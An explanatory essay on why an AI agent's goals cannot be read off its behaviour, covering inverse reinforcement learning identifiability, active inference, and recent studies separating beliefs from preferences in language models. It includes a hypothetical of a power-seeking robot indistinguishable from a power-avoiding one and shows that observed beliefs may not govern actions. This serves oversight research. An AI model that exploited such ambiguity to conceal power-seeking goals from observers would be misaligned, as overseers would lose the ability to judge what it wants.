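Economists and machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for decades. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that there are usually more unknowns than the data can determine. For a robot with 10 locations and 4 actions, a complete record of its behaviour gives 30 independent numbers, three action probabilities for each location. From these, the observer would need to infer 40 rewards and 360 probabilities describing the robot's beliefs about what its actions do.

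They review several ways to make up the difference:

- Assume the goal is known and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so their choice of serves can reveal what they believe about their chances.
- Assume the agent's beliefs are accurate and infer the goal. This is risky for an AI system whose mistakes are part of what people want to find.
- Assume the reward for one action in each state, such as a value of zero for giving up.
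- Observe the agent in environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects.

A model can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong. An observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. For the delivery robot, that gives "left" a reward of ln 0.8 and reproduces its behaviour exactly, but it also predicts that the robot will keep going left after the dock moves. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that behaviour is generally not enough to identify the best policy for agents that discount the future non-exponentially, as people often do.

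Even with unlimited experiments, an observer can't identify an agent's goals without knowing how the agent turns them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable method of planning. A robot that wants to avoid power but always picks the worst plan for its goals acts just like a competent robot that wants power. Choosing the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple. The observer therefore needs an assumption about how rational the agent is, which observation alone cannot supply.

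### Does active inference do better than inverse reinforcement learning?

Active inference supplies such an assumption, which is that the system minimises expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues say that if an active inference agent acts strangely, the cause is its beliefs, preferences or model, never its way of deciding. That is true of an agent built to decide this way, but for a language model the assumption is a hypothesis that the observer has to test before relying on the preferences inferred from it.

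The framework makes the observer model the agent's own beliefs, which may differ from the facts, but inverse reinforcement learning can do that too. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) jointly infer an expert's reward function and the expert's model of the world. They warn that without further constraints, an observer cannot tell a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They therefore assume in advance that the expert's model is fairly accurate, which they say solves the problem only "to some extent". Active inference has the same ambiguity, because a simple formula converts rewards into preference distributions.

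Expected free energy helps by fixing how much information counts relative to log preference. An agent's choices between learning something and getting what it prefers can therefore reveal how strong its preferences are, separately from its precision. But if the system does not use this weighting, curiosity is just one more possible explanation for its choices. A robot with no preferences would also go left 80% of the time if it expected to gain 1.39 nats more information there.

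### Measuring beliefs and preferences in language models

Several teams have recently tried to separate beliefs from preferences in language models, using methods other than active inference. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) fixed the preferences by stating the payoffs. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. In some questions they asked for a probability, and in others they specified the costs of each kind of mistake or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted the other answers well. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of these models, but it doesn't show what they prefer when nobody states the payoffs.

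Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred the models' preferences from three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, allowing for limited planning and random errors. Preferences and decision habits inferred from one game had some predictive value in the others, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. They note that a model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, expects a favour in return, or has misjudged its opponent.

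Observers can also look inside an AI system, which psychiatrists can do only crudely with patients. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, as it looked for a key and a door in a small grid world. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its actions. Before gpt-oss-20b reasoned about a move, they could read its location to within one square 95.5% of the time. Their preference model was much weaker, predicting 45.2% of gpt-oss-20b's actions after reasoning, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

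In three of the failures examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The fault probably lay in how the model turned what it knew into an action, since neither a false belief nor a wish to hit walls is a likely explanation. Changing the model's written reasoning could redirect its choice, but editing its activations had little effect. An observer can therefore find a belief inside a system even when that belief does not control what the system does, and the same could be true of a preference.
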